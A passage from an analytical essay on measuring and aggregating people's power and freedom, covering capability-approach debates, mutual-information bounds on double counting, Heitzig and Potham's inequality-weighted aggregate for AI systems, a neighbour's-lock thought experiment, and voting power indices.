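### Replies from the capability literature

Basu and López-Calva mention that the problem doesn't arise if we describe the economy as a game. Each player then has a set of strategies that doesn't depend on what anyone else chooses. In the locked room, "go for the key" and "stay where you are" are always available, and all ten people can go for the key at once. But this avoids the conflict only by counting attempts instead of results. The ten people would have the same strategies even if someone welded the door shut. Schokkaert asks how we should compare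 two games in which a person has the same strategies but the other players have different ones, and we can't answer that by listing the person's strategies.

Another approach is to evaluate societies by what people actually achieve, which Basu and López-Calva think may be unavoidable for now. Different people's achievements can't conflict, because they have all happened. The United Nations' Human Development Index does this with figures such as life expectancy and education. But nobody leaves either of Schmidt's two rooms, so the two rooms would score the same on a measure of achievements.

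Schokkaert prefers what Sen calls refined functionings, which describe what someone did together with the choice they had. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but could have eaten more. Schokkaert finds refined functionings promising because they don't require a complete list of everything each person could have done. They would be more informative than achievements alone, but to decide whether Anna "stayed when she could have left", we still have to know whether she could have left, which depends on what we assume about the other nine.

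Schokkaert also separates Basu's objection from some sociologists' complaint that the capability approach is too individualistic and ignores society. He thinks the complaint rests on a misunderstanding, since the approach has always allowed a person's social surroundings to affect what they can do. Basu's point is harder to answer because it concerns how to define one person's options when those options depend on what others choose.

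The same difficulty affects surveys. Schokkaert describes a questionnaire with over 60 indicators of what people can do, which researchers have used in national surveys in Britain and Argentina. The answers can reveal a lot about individuals, including the obstacles they face. But if we asked Cohen's ten prisoners separately whether they could leave, all ten could truthfully say yes. To discover that they could not all leave, we would also need to ask how the door works.

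### Three remedies

We could count only options that can all be used at once, discount each option by its chance of success, or report individual and collective freedom separately. The differences are clearest when we vary how many people Cohen's door lets out. All figures in the table are in bits. The discounted figures again assume that each of the others tries to leave half the time.

| People the door lets out | Sum if the others stay put | Sum of compossible options only | Sum discounted by chance of success | Joint power |
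|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.56 | 3.46 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 8.23 | 9.32 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 9.997 | 9.999 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The compossible count treats people as free to do something only if they could all do it at once. Steiner applied a similar test to rights, where it has a clear purpose, but it is too strict as a measure of power. The count adds nothing for the first nine places and 10 bits for the last. It also treats Gray's telephone subscribers as having no power to make a call at any given moment.

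Schmidt mentions a weaker version that requires only a certain proportion of people to be able to use the option together. If the proportion were half, the total would jump from 0 to 10 once the door could let out five people, and there is no obvious reason to choose that proportion over another. He prefers the republican view partly because it doesn't imply that telephone users are unfree. The other subscribers could keep me from phoning only if enough of them acted together, which they rarely do, and having a telephone network gives everyone more options.

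Discounting by the chance of success gives credit for each additional place and is easy to combine with Heitzig and Potham's measure, which already uses probabilities. However, it makes no difference in Cohen's original story. If we know that none of the others will try to leave, each person's chance is 1 and the sum goes back to 10 bits. A total based only on the discounted figures would rise if the prisoners lost interest in leaving, even though the door still worked the same way.

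A low chance can also have causes unrelated to conflict. Cote's measure gives less weight to options that a person is less able to carry out, for example because of weakness of will. Anna might have a 0.20 chance of leaving because nine others want the key, or because she can rarely bring herself to get up. A wider door would help her only in the first case. The discounted figure is the same in both, so we can't tell from it which change would increase her power.

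Reporting the two kinds of freedom separately avoids this problem. For Cohen's room with nobody else trying to leave, individual power would sum to 10 bits, while joint power would be 3.46 bits. For Schmidt's second room, both figures would be 10 bits. The difference between the figures for Cohen's room shows the conflict even when everyone is content to stay.

Schmidt opposes counting collective freedom in addition to individual freedom. He argues that freedom matters because it is valuable for individuals, and he shares Isaiah Berlin's worry that governments can use a group's supposed freedom as an excuse to restrict its members. Individual freedom can also include things that people do together. If Tim can skate in a formation only when others join him, that option already counts toward his individual freedom. These are good reasons not to let a gain in joint power offset an individual's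 loss, but we can still report joint power next to the individual figures.

He also asks which groups we should include. Someone might belong to a class, a church, a circle of hip-hop fans and the group of everyone with the same surname. Even a room of ten people contains 1,023 possible groups. This is less of a problem when we aggregate human power, because the relevant group is everyone whose power we are adding up.

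So it is probably best to report joint power for that whole group, along with individual figures that account for competition. For the locked room, this means 3.46 bits for the ten people together and 0.06 bits for each of them when each of the others tries half the time. To report a figure for a smaller group, such as the town's workers, we also have to state what we assume about everyone outside it. For example, we get 44.1 bits for the workers by assuming that no newcomers take the openings first.

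## Comparing the sum with what the group can do together

In the locked room, each combination either could or couldn't happen, so we compared the sum with joint power by counting combinations. When results also depend on chance or on other people's habits, the comparison has to use probabilities. We can make it with mutual information, which is already part of the definition of empowerment and also lets us test for double counting.

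### What an action tells an observer

Mutual information is defined using entropy, which measures uncertainty. Learning that a result with probability p happened gives an observer log₂ (1/p) bits of information. The *entropy*, H, is the average of this amount over all possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a flip of a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

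Suppose Anna and Ben each toss a coin to decide whether to turn their key to the strongbox. The box opens a quarter of the time, so the entropy of the result S is

H(S) = ¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ (4/3) = 0.81 bits

Now suppose an observer finds out what Anna did. If she left her key alone, the box is certainly shut. If she turned it, the result depends on Ben's coin, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. On average 0.5 bits remain, so learning Anna's action reduces the observer's uncertainty about the result by 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. This reduction is the mutual information I(A;S). Learning only Ben's action also reduces the uncertainty by 0.31 bits, so the sum is 0.62 bits.

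An observer who already knows what Ben did learns more from Anna's action than one who doesn't. Half the time Ben has turned his key, so Anna's action determines the result and the observer learns 1 bit from it. Otherwise her action makes no difference and the observer learns 0 bits. The average, written I(A;S|B), is 0.5 bits, and the sum for the two people is 1.00 bits.

An observer who learns both actions has no uncertainty left about S, so the joint information, I(A,B;S), is the full 0.81 bits, which lies between the two sums.

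### Proof of the two bounds

The joint information always lies between the two sums if people act independently, meaning that one person's action tells us nothing about another's. The proof uses the chain rule, which says that we can learn two actions one after the other and add up what we learn:

I(A,B;S) = I(A;S) + I(B;S|A)

For the strongbox, this is 0.81 = 0.31 + 0.50. The next step is to show that Ben's action tells us at least as much when we know Anna's as when we don't. We can calculate what Ben's action tells us about Anna's action and the result together in two ways, depending on which we learn first:

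I(A;B) + I(B;S|A) = I(B;S) + I(A;B|S)

Independence makes I(A;B) zero, and I(A;B|S) can't be negative, so I(B;S|A) is at least I(B;S). The same is true with the names swapped. Putting the smaller quantity for Ben into the chain rule gives the lower bound, and putting the larger one for Anna into it gives the upper bound:

I(A;S) + I(B;S) ≤ I(A,B;S) ≤ I(A;S|B) + I(B;S|A)

The extra term I(A;B|S) measures how much two independent actions depend on each other once the result is known. For example, if the box is shut and Anna turned her key, Ben can't have turned his. For the strongbox this term is 0.19 bits, so the joint information differs from each of the two sums by 0.19 bits. With two people, the joint information is always halfway between the two sums.

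For n people, the bounds are

Σ I(Aᵢ;S) ≤ I(A₁,…,Aₙ;S) ≤ Σ I(Aᵢ;S | everyone else's actions)

The proof adds one person at a time. By the chain rule, each person's contribution is how much an observer learns from their action if the observer already knows the actions of the people added before them. This amount lies between how much an observer would learn if they knew nobody else's action and how much an observer would learn if they knew everybody else's.

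The table gives all three quantities, in bits, when everyone tosses a coin.

| Arrangement | Sum, others unknown | Joint information | Sum, others known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lamps with a switch each | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strongbox with two keys | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Staircase lamp, two switches | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Staircase lamp, three switches | 0 | 1 | 3 |

If each person's power is measured with the others treated as unknown, the sum never double counts. Any shortfall from the joint information is what people control only in combination. If the others are treated as known, the sum includes this combined control, and any excess over the joint information is double counting. When the two sums are equal, as they are for separate lamps, adding up individual power neither misses nor double counts anything.

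The test fails if people have planned together. Suppose Anna and Ben toss a single coin and both turn their keys only if it comes up heads. We can then work out the whole result from either person's action, so the sum with the others unknown is 2 bits. Once we know what one of them did, we learn nothing new from the other's action, so the sum with the others known is zero. The joint information is 1 bit, which is below the supposed lower bound of 2 bits and above the supposed upper bound of zero.

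### One pattern of behaviour at a time

All three figures have to come from the same pattern of behaviour. Empowerment doesn't meet this condition, because it is calculated using the best pattern for each person separately. Salge and colleagues point out that this pattern also differs from how someone trying to increase their empowerment would act.

Suppose Anna and Ben always turn their keys. The box is always open, so there is no uncertainty and all three figures are zero. But each person has 1 bit of empowerment, because either could still shut the box. The sum of 2 bits exceeds both bounds and their joint power of 1 bit. Each person's 1 bit depends on the other always turning their key, so no single pattern of behaviour produces both.

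Joint information under one pattern can also be much less than joint power. When Anna and Ben toss coins, the joint information is 0.81 bits because the box is shut three quarters of the time. If each turned their key 71% of the time, the box would be open half the time and the joint information would be 1 bit. For the box with ten keys, tossing coins gives only 0.011 bits. The bounds still hold, but they describe a group that makes very poor use of the box.

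Shah and colleagues make the separate maximisations consistent by looking for patterns that form a Nash equilibrium, with each agent's empowerment as its reward. The strongbox has an equilibrium in which each person turns their key 39% of the time and has 0.24 bits of empowerment, and another in which neither ever turns a key and both have zero. Since the agents act independently in an equilibrium, the lower bound applies and the sum can't double count, but it can still be far too low.

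The linked pendulums give some idea of what such a sum can miss. When the right-hand motor worked to increase the left-hand pendulum's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand pendulum could reach the upright position with a motor too weak to get it there otherwise. In a flock of 100 agents, 99 increased the empowerment of a single leader by lining up with one another, but lost their own freedom of direction.

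### Several senders and one receiver

The upper sum has a more concrete interpretation in communication theory. A *multiple-access channel* has several senders and one receiver, like several phones transmitting to the same mast. What the receiver gets depends on all the signals at once. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) uses this channel to model several agents acting on one world. The agents' actions are the signals sent, and the next state of the world is the signal received.

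Suppose Anna and Ben use the strongbox over and over to send separate messages to someone who can see only whether it is open. If R_A and R_B are the average numbers of bits they send per use, the limits are

R_A ≤ I(A;S|B)

R_B ≤ I(B;S|A)

R_A + R_B ≤ I(A,B;S)

With coin-toss behaviour, Anna and Ben can each send up to 0.5 bits, but their total can't exceed 0.81. If Anna sends 0.5, Ben can send only 0.31. The upper sum of 1.00 double counts because it adds two rates that they can't both reach at once.

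In these formulas, the observer knows Ben's action when learning Anna's, but Anna doesn't know Ben's action. If she did and responded to it, their actions would no longer be independent. Capdepuy and colleagues note that two people acting at the same moment can take account of each other only through something they both already know, such as a plan.

*Total capacity* is the most joint information people can achieve by acting independently, while *joint capacity* is the most they can achieve if they coordinate. Suppose two people each put a coin in a jar or don't, and an observer counts the coins. Acting independently, they can convey at most 1.5 bits, because a total of one coin comes up too often. By coordinating, they can make all three totals equally likely and convey log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

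Coordination can matter much more than this. In another of their examples, two people each choose a result. If they choose the same one, they get it, and otherwise chance decides. They have at most 0.5 bits if they choose independently, but 1 bit if they always agree.

Capdepuy and colleagues sampled from about 1.5 million channels with two people, two actions each and four possible results, and coordination never more than doubled the capacity. Searches with other numbers of actions and results found no exceptions either. If this is always true, a total that assumes independence will be at least half of what the group can do together.

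A total based on independent choices can leave out most of a group's power. Suppose Anna and Ben are trying to meet at one of 15 cafés. There are 16 possible results, because they either meet at one of the cafés or miss each other. If they can agree beforehand, they can produce any of these results, so they have 4 bits of power. If they choose independently, they can't get more than 1.6 bits, because the more cafés they use, the more often they miss each other.

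Physical crowding seems to cause less trouble. Capdepuy and colleagues also put two agents on a row of tiles. Each could step left, step right or stay put, but they couldn't share a tile. When they started two tiles apart, their joint capacity was 3.17 bits, the same as for two separate agents with three options each. When they started side by side, it was 2.58 bits with coordination and 2.5 without. Adding 1.58 bits for each agent would then double count, but lacking coordination reduces their joint capacity only slightly.

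Coordination also makes it harder to decide whose power we are measuring. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that a shared signal can't increase the information people send beyond what was already in the signal. We can credit Anna and Ben with the 4 bits if they agree on a café by talking it over, but if their employer texts them both an address every morning, the result reflects only the employer's decision.

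### Freedom as mutual information in games

Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, proposes a total that meets the independence condition by design. He imagines a policy maker who has to choose between institutions and knows how people behave in them, but not what they want. If the policy maker's preferences satisfy six conditions, they take the form

Σ (expected value of person i's outcomes + dᵢ × Fᵢ)

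where Fᵢ is the mutual information between person i's strategy and the outcomes that matter for that person, and dᵢ is a weight. One of the conditions is that the value of leaving a choice to a person rather than to chance doesn't depend on what other choices people are making.

His main example is the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s, where drivers frequently made black passengers give up their seats to white ones. Suppose a passenger walks on exactly the days when the driver would have called the police, and rides in her seat on the days when he would have obeyed the law. The passenger and the driver then each seem to control whether she walks or rides. If the two kinds of day are equally common, each gets 1 bit and the sum is 2 bits, although there are only two outcomes.

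Rommeswinkel responds by modeling the reason for the correlation. If hot weather makes her want to walk and also puts the driver in a foul mood, the weather determines what happens and neither of them gets any credit. If she looks to see who is driving and avoids the drivers who discriminate, her plan is the same every day, and the credit goes to the driver. In both cases the strategies are independent once we describe them fully, so the lower bound applies. With equal weights, the sum of everyone's freedom cannot exceed the joint information. The sum can still be much too low. For example, it is zero for the staircase lamp when both switches are coin tosses.

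Unlike empowerment, this measure depends on how often people actually make each choice. Rosa Parks could give up her seat or refuse in 1955, so counting her options would give her 1 bit. Rommeswinkel thinks this overstates the freedom of passengers in general, because hardly any of them dared to refuse. If 1% refuse and the police arrest them all, the measure gives the role of passenger 0.08 bits.

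That fits the example well, but it has strange consequences. If more passengers refused and went to jail, F would rise, and only the other part of the formula could reflect that jail is bad for them. If everyone in some role happily made the same choice, F would be zero however many alternatives they had. The measure describes how much the differences in people's choices affect the outcome, which is not quite the same as the range of outcomes they could bring about.

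### When people influence each other over time

So far, everyone has acted once. Over a longer period, Anna's choices affect Ben's, and his affect hers. Suppose Anna chooses tea or coffee every morning and Ben chooses every evening. The mutual information between their records measures how closely the records are connected, but not who influenced whom.

*Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two directions. From Anna's choices X to Ben's choices Y, it is

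I(X→Y) = I(X₁;Y₁) + I(X₁,X₂;Y₂|Y₁) + …

Each term is what Anna's choices so far tell us about Ben's latest choice that his own earlier choices didn't. In 2005, Massey and Massey proved a conservation law, which Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, extend to any stretch of time. The law is

I(X;Y) = I(X→Y) + I(Y→X)

where the last term uses only the choices Ben made before each of Anna's. If Ben copies ten of Anna's coin-toss choices over a month, Anna copies four of his, and nothing else connects them, their records share 14 bits, of which 10 flow from Anna to Ben and 4 from Ben to Anna.

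Despite its name, the conservation law doesn't fix the total on the left, so Anna can gain influence without Ben losing any, unlike on Steiner's view of freedom. If Ben starts copying five more of Anna's choices, her influence rises to 15 bits, his can stay at 4, and the records share 19. The total can't exceed 30 bits, because the two records can't share more than the smaller one can hold, and a record of 30 choices between two drinks holds at most 30 bits. Abel and colleagues prove a limit of this kind and show that when influence in one direction reaches it, there is none in the other.

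*Plasticity* is the influence of what an agent observes on what it does. When two people observe only each other, one person's plasticity is the other's empowerment. For example, if Alice and Bob are playing poker, the more chips Alice has, the more bets she can make, and the more her bets can affect what Bob does. Adding Alice's influence on Bob to Bob's responsiveness to Alice would count the same bits twice.

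We also can't tell from the law who has power over whom. A good poker player responds to every bet, so a lot of information flows to him, and he may win because of it. But if Ben never drinks coffee because Anna has threatened him, and she never has to repeat the threat, their records may share no information. Abel and colleagues, following Capdepuy, distinguish the influence someone actually has from the most they could have. That distinction helps with the threat, but the law holds for only one pattern of behaviour at a time. Anna could lead on every day of the month, and so could Ben, so their two maxima add up to nearly twice the ceiling.

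The formula also has a problem when two people's actions share a common cause. If Anna and Ben each take an umbrella when the forecast is for rain, the formula attributes all the shared information to whoever leaves the house first. Even without a common cause, the law covers only the influence two people have on each other. If two people each set one of the staircase switches by tossing a coin, they have no influence on each other, but together they control the light.

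### Measuring every subgroup

A more thorough approach would be to measure the power of every group as well as every individual. This would mean giving each group a list of collective goals, working out its chance of attaining each, and basing the total on all the groups' powers. Heitzig and Potham mention this alternative in a footnote, but they build their aggregate from individual powers only.

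Measuring the power of every subgroup would capture what people can do only together, but n people form 2ⁿ subgroups, counting the empty one. For thirty people, that is over a billion. Each subgroup also needs its own list of goals and a model of how its members would act together.

Adding up the power of every possible group would make double counting far worse. With ten people and ten separate lamps, a group of k people has k bits of power. Every person belongs to half of the groups, so the total is 5,120 bits, although the ten people together have only 10.

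To avoid this, we could count only what each group adds beyond the smaller groups within it. For a pair, this is the pair's power minus the two individual powers. It is zero for separate lamps. For the coin-toss strongbox, it is 0.19 bits if we treat the other person as unknown and −0.19 bits if we treat them as known. A positive figure means the pair can do something together that their individual figures leave out, and a negative figure means their individual figures overlap.

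Checking only pairs can miss information that a larger group has together, though it would take much less computation, since thirty people form only 435 pairs. For example, when three people toss coins to set three switches on one lamp, every individual and every pair has zero bits of information about the light, while all three together have 1 bit.

So in most cases it still seems best to give a figure for each person and one for the whole group, as with the locked room. This requires n + 1 figures instead of 2ⁿ. We can add a figure for a particular group, such as a trade union or a household, when we have reason to think its members act together.

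## Combining individual powers into one number

When some people gain power and others lose it, a list of individual figures doesn't show whether the change is for the better. An AI system that chooses its actions by their effect on human power has to rank such changes, so it needs a rule for combining the figures. The simplest rule is to add them up, but then one person's gain can cancel out another's loss. Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives more weight to the least powerful people.

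### The formula

They define present aggregate power as

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + 2^(−ξI₃) + …)

with one term for each person. I₁, I₂ and so on are the individual powers, and ξ, or xi, is a positive number.

The formula is easiest to understand when ξ is 1. Someone with I bits can reliably choose among 2^I outcomes, so each term is 1 divided by that person's number of options. A person with one option contributes 1, a person with two contributes ½, and a person with a thousand contributes 0.001. The sum is larger when people have less power, so the minus sign makes P go up when anyone gains power.

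When the landlord moved Ben's switch into Anna's flat, the sum of their powers didn't change, but P fell from −log₂(½ + ½) = 0 to −log₂(¼ + 1) ≈ −0.32.

A larger ξ gives more weight to the least powerful. If ξ is very large, the ranking depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power, and if ξ is close to zero, the ranking is nearly the same as the one given by the plain sum. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* sets ξ to 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. If Anna and Ben have two options each, their terms add up to 1. If Ben has only one left, his term alone is 1, so no number of extra options for Anna can make up for his loss.

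Heitzig and Potham prove a more general version. Giving more power to k other people who start with 1 bit each can't make up for reducing one person from 1 bit to zero, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This covers up to three other people when ξ = 2 and up to 1,023 when ξ = 10.

With ξ = 1, the protection is weak in a large group. Ben's loss adds ½ to the total of the terms, and each person who goes from two options to three subtracts ⅙, so four such people outweigh his loss. With a plain sum, two would be enough. If the others start with a thousand options each, it takes more than 500 of them to outweigh his loss, however much each one gains.

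There is some evidence that even a plain sum helps bystanders if it includes them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to maximise one user's empowerment. In one experiment, this reduced a bystander's empowerment in 106 of 110 layouts. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment, the bystander's rose in 52% of those 106 layouts, with no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. In P, the weights follow from ξ, but someone still has to choose ξ.

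### Where the formula comes from

Heitzig and Potham derive P from conditions it must meet. *Individualism* requires P to depend only on people's individual powers. *Anonymity* means that P stays the same if people swap powers. *Independence* says that if someone has the same power in two situations, the size of that power can't affect which situation ranks higher. P must also rise whenever anyone's power rises, and adding an all-powerful person must leave it unchanged. Together these conditions imply that P can be calculated from a sum with a separate term for each person.

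The next condition is that the ranking of two situations shouldn't change if everyone's goals take longer to reach, so that the same discount applies to all of them. This discount lowers everyone's power by the same number of bits, and only three kinds of sum then keep their ranking: the plain sum, sums that give more weight to the most powerful, and sums that give more weight to the least powerful. Heitzig and Potham also require P to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, and only the third kind does this.

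### The same score whoever controls whom

Each term in the formula depends on one person's power, so the formula cannot represent a relation between two people. Suppose four neighbours have 2 bits each, and each of them gets a lock on somebody else's door but never uses it. If the state of that door counts towards the lock owner's power, each neighbour now has 3 bits. The locks might form a ring, so that everyone depends on one other person's restraint. Or three neighbours might have locks on the door of the fourth, S, who has a lock on one of theirs. S is much worse off in the second case, but P is 1 in both, up from 0 before anyone had a lock.

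Anonymity has a similar effect over time. Suppose Anna and Ben share a car that gives whoever has it 2 bits for the day and leaves the other with none. P is −0.32 every day, whether they take turns or Anna always keeps the car. Heitzig and Potham combine power across people each day before combining the daily figures, so their long-term aggregate is also the same in both cases. In an appendix, they describe the opposite order, combining each person's power over a lifetime first. With ξ = 2 and their parameters for time and uncertainty set to 1, taking turns then scores higher, but with ξ = 1 the two arrangements still tie.

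Independence is practical because a system comparing two actions can ignore everyone whose power is the same either way. According to the 2025 version, a sum of separate terms can also be estimated by sampling. But sometimes the people left out matter. Suppose a third neighbour, T, has the same power whether or not M gets a lock on S's door. Independence requires us to rank the two outcomes the same way whether T is an ordinary neighbour or a landlord who could evict both M and S.

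Any error in the individual figures also carries over into P. For the strongbox, P is 0, −0.68 or −1, depending on whether we assume the other person turns their key always, half the time or never, although joint power is the same in all three cases. Cohen's locked room and the room that everyone can leave both score −2.32 if we assume the others stay in the room. Weighting the least powerful makes cancellation less likely, but it doesn't prevent double counting or account for what people can do only together.

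### When adding is sound

One person's power adds up across situations that don't interact, as with Anna's lamp and radio. Heitzig and Potham require the same of P when there is only one person, which is why the formula for P also has a logarithm.

They can't require the values of P for independent places to add up when there are several people. Suppose Anna has 2 bits of power in the kitchen and none in the garden, Ben has none in the kitchen and 2 bits in the garden, and nothing in one place affects the other. P is −0.32 for each place on its own, which adds up to −0.64. But P is 1 for both places together, because Anna and Ben then have 2 bits each, with Ben's power in the garden making up for his lack of power in the kitchen.

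Heitzig and Potham say additivity fails because of the condition about delay. That can't be the whole explanation, since the plain sum of everyone's power meets that condition and is additive. The plain sum fails other conditions, because it changes when we add an all-powerful person and doesn't change when power moves from a strong person to a weak one. So if we give more weight to the least powerful, we can no longer score separate parts of people's lives and add up the results.

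It also means that P isn't a total in the ordinary sense. For ten people with a lamp each, the sum and the joint power are both 10 bits, but P is 1 − log₂ 10, or −2.32. With ξ = 1, P for n people with I bits each is I − log₂ n, so it falls as the group grows, even if nobody loses power. If a village has 100 people with 10 bits each, P is 3.36. If a baby with 0 bits is born there, P falls to −0.13. When somebody dies, P falls if the system still counts them with 0 bits and rises if it removes them. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics "in very large contexts", but this one arises with only about 100 people. P is therefore suitable only for comparing situations that involve the same people.

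### Would the system give M the lock?

Heitzig and Potham suggest, without a formal analysis, that a system that raises their aggregate will be even less likely to give people the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves, because the aggregate penalizes inequality. The 2025 version discusses only self-harm. M's lock on S's door is a simple test of the claim. The table gives P for ξ = 1.

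| Situation | P if the door counts towards M's power | P if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| There is no lock | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M has a lock and never uses it | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| M uses it half the time | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| S expects the worst | −0.17 | −0.32 |
| Each has a lock and neither uses it | 2.00 | 1.00 |

If the door counts and the system predicts that M will use the lock half the time, giving her the lock reduces P from 1.00 to 0.52, so the system has a reason to refuse. If it predicts that she will never use the lock, giving it to her raises P to 1.42, so the system has a reason to do so even though she could then lock S in.

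The dividing line is at about 25% of days, compared with 42% for the plain sum, so aversion to inequality makes the system more cautious. Raising ξ to 2 moves the line to 18%, and a ξ of 10 moves it to about 5%. But no value of ξ moves it to zero, because P must rise when M's power rises and S's stays the same. For the same reason, any aggregate that depends only on individual powers and rises with each of them is higher with the unused lock.

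One might reply that the unused lock can't arise in Heitzig and Potham's model. Four of M's eight goals require the door to be locked, so if she acts on all eight, the model predicts she will lock it half the time. If fear of prison would stop her from locking the door even when she wanted to, she couldn't attain those four goals and would have only 2 bits.

This is a good reply as long as the system uses the same goals to measure M's power and to predict her behaviour. But a system might instead predict what M will do from her years of leaving S alone, while still measuring her power over all eight goals. As an extension, Heitzig and Potham propose that a system could learn what people actually want and weight their possible goals accordingly. If M will certainly never want the door locked, the lock would add nothing to her power. But this would make a person's power depend on what they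 are likely to want, and one attraction of the original measure was that it avoided this.

Caution about the future helps somewhat. Suppose M will either leave the lock alone forever or lock S in every day, and the system will learn which soon after giving her the lock. With the parameters for time and uncertainty set to 1, the system gives M the lock unless the chance that she will imprison S is above 17%. Doubling the system's aversion to uncertainty lowers this threshold to 10%, which still seems far too high for a risk of permanent imprisonment.

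Aversion to inequality can even favour the lock. When both neighbours have locks, they are equally powerful, so giving more weight to the weaker one makes no difference, and the dividing line goes back to 42%. If M is instead housebound and has no choices, while S has his usual four places to go, P is −0.32. If M then gets the lock and uses it half the time, she gains 1 bit and S loses 1.19, but P rises to −0.10 because she started with less and the two are now more equal. The system would therefore let her lock S in every other day.

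### Four remedies

We could count only M's power over her own situation. The unused lock then leaves P at 1.00, and giving the lock to a housebound M lowers P from −0.32 to −0.65. This keeps the formula and its proofs and removes the system's reason for handing out locks. But someone has to decide where each person's situation ends, and public decisions need a separate measure. P also still doesn't reflect any harm from a lock that M never uses. We could include that harm by replacing S's expected power with what he can guarantee, but then almost everyone in a busy street would count as powerless.

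Adding terms for groups, which Heitzig and Potham mention as an alternative, would give Anna and Ben credit for being able to open the strongbox together. But these terms wouldn't help with the lock. Without the lock, M and S can together produce 16 combinations of places. With it, they can still produce all 16, because they can agree to leave the door open, and they can produce 20 if we also count the state of the door. So the lock either leaves their joint power the same or increases it. This remedy also takes the most computation.

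A third option is to subtract a penalty for control over others. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with AI agents rather than people. They measured one agent's power over another by how much the other's reward would fall if the first took its most damaging action for one step. In one test, two agents made soup in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Sharing a pot was faster than using only private ones, but it let one agent spoil the other's soup with the wrong ingredient. With the penalty, the power over the two agents fell from 217 and 204 to between 71 and 118, depending on the training method. The reward for soup fell from 104.9 to about 94.

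A penalty of this kind doesn't depend on how likely the damage is, so it applies even to an unused lock. If M locked the door, S's power would fall from 2 bits to zero. Subtracting λ times this loss from P makes the lock unattractive when λ is above 0.21.

But the penalty also discourages cooperation, because relying on someone gives that person the power to let you down. Anna and Ben would incur it by sharing a strongbox, and parents by looking after a child. The penalty also needs its own rule for combining people. With more than two agents, Li and Dennis averaged over all the others, but left open which rule is best. If one of S's hundred neighbours has a lock on his door, the average loss is only 0.02 bits. Using the largest loss instead would stop the average from hiding this, but the score would be the same whether one neighbour had a lock or all hundred did.

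The last remedy is to use the aggregate as a limit rather than a target. In one version that Heitzig and Potham describe, the system helps its user but may take an action only if the expected long-term aggregate is at least as good as if today's level of power lasted forever. Such a system could still give M the unused lock if she asked, but it would have no incentive to do so otherwise. Errors in the measure matter less because the system doesn't search for ways to exploit them. But the system also has no incentive to help anyone other than its user beyond what the limit requires. Heitzig and Potham warn that some limits may be impossible to meet. During a drought, for example, every available action might reduce the aggregate, and the system would then need another rule for choosing among them.

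The first and last of these work well together. If M's control of the door doesn't count and the aggregate is only a limit, the system gains nothing by handing out locks, and it isn't allowed to give M one if it expects M to use it. S would still depend on M's goodwill, so it would make sense to separately limit how far anyone's guaranteed power may fall. Someone would then have to decide how much guaranteed power people may give up voluntarily. Otherwise, if S sleepwalks and wants M to have the lock for that reason, S couldn't give it to M.

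## Checking the method on voting bodies

To decide whether M should get a lock, we had to guess how often she would use it. With voting bodies, we have to guess less, because a written rule specifies which combinations of votes pass a proposal. Power is still hard to add up, because what one vote can do depends on all the others. But a small committee can vote in few enough ways that we can list them all and calculate the totals exactly.

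### Two measures of a vote

Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist, published the first measure of voting power in 1946, when many people hoped the United Nations would become a world government. Felsenthal and Machover recount in *Voting Power Measurement* (2004) that other researchers overlooked his work and that several, including the American lawyer John Banzhaf in 1965, reinvented parts of it.

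The *Penrose-Banzhaf measure* is the probability that a voter is decisive when all the others vote yes or no with equal chance. A voter is decisive if changing their vote would change the result while the other votes stay the same. Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara form a committee. Under majority rule, Anna is decisive when Ben and Cara disagree, which happens in two of the four ways they can vote, so her measure is ½. If a proposal needs all three votes, she is decisive only when Ben and Cara both vote yes, so her measure is ¼.

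The game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different measure in 1954. To calculate the *Shapley-Shubik index*, we imagine that people join the supporters of a proposal one at a time in a random order. The pivotal voter is the one who gives the proposal enough support to pass, and a voter's index is the proportion of orders in which they are pivotal. Three people can join in six orders. Under majority rule the second person to join is pivotal, and under unanimity the third is. Anna is second in two orders and third in two, so her index is ⅓ under either rule.

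The two measures can also distribute power differently. Suppose Anna can pass a proposal alone, and Ben and Cara can pass one together. Anna is decisive unless Ben and Cara both vote yes, so her Penrose-Banzhaf measure is ¾. Ben is decisive only if Anna votes no and Cara votes yes, so his measure is ¼, as is Cara's. In the Shapley-Shubik calculation, Anna is pivotal whenever she joins first or second, so she gets ⅔, and the other two get ⅙ each.

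Under an odd-even rule, an extreme case that no real committee would adopt, a proposal passes if the number of yes votes is odd. Changing any one vote changes the result, however the others vote, so all three voters have a Penrose-Banzhaf measure of 1. The Shapley-Shubik index doesn't apply, because a new supporter can turn a winning group into a losing one.

| Rule | Penrose-Banzhaf (Anna, Ben, Cara) | Sum | Shapley-Shubik (Anna, Ben, Cara) | Sum | Joint information |
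|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | ½, ½, ½ | 1.5 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 | 1 bit |
| Unanimity | ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.75 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 | 0.54 bits |
| Anna alone, or Ben and Cara together | ¾, ¼, ¼ | 1.25 | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ | 1 | 0.95 bits |
| Anna decides | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Odd-even | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | – | – | 1 bit |

### What the Penrose-Banzhaf sum counts

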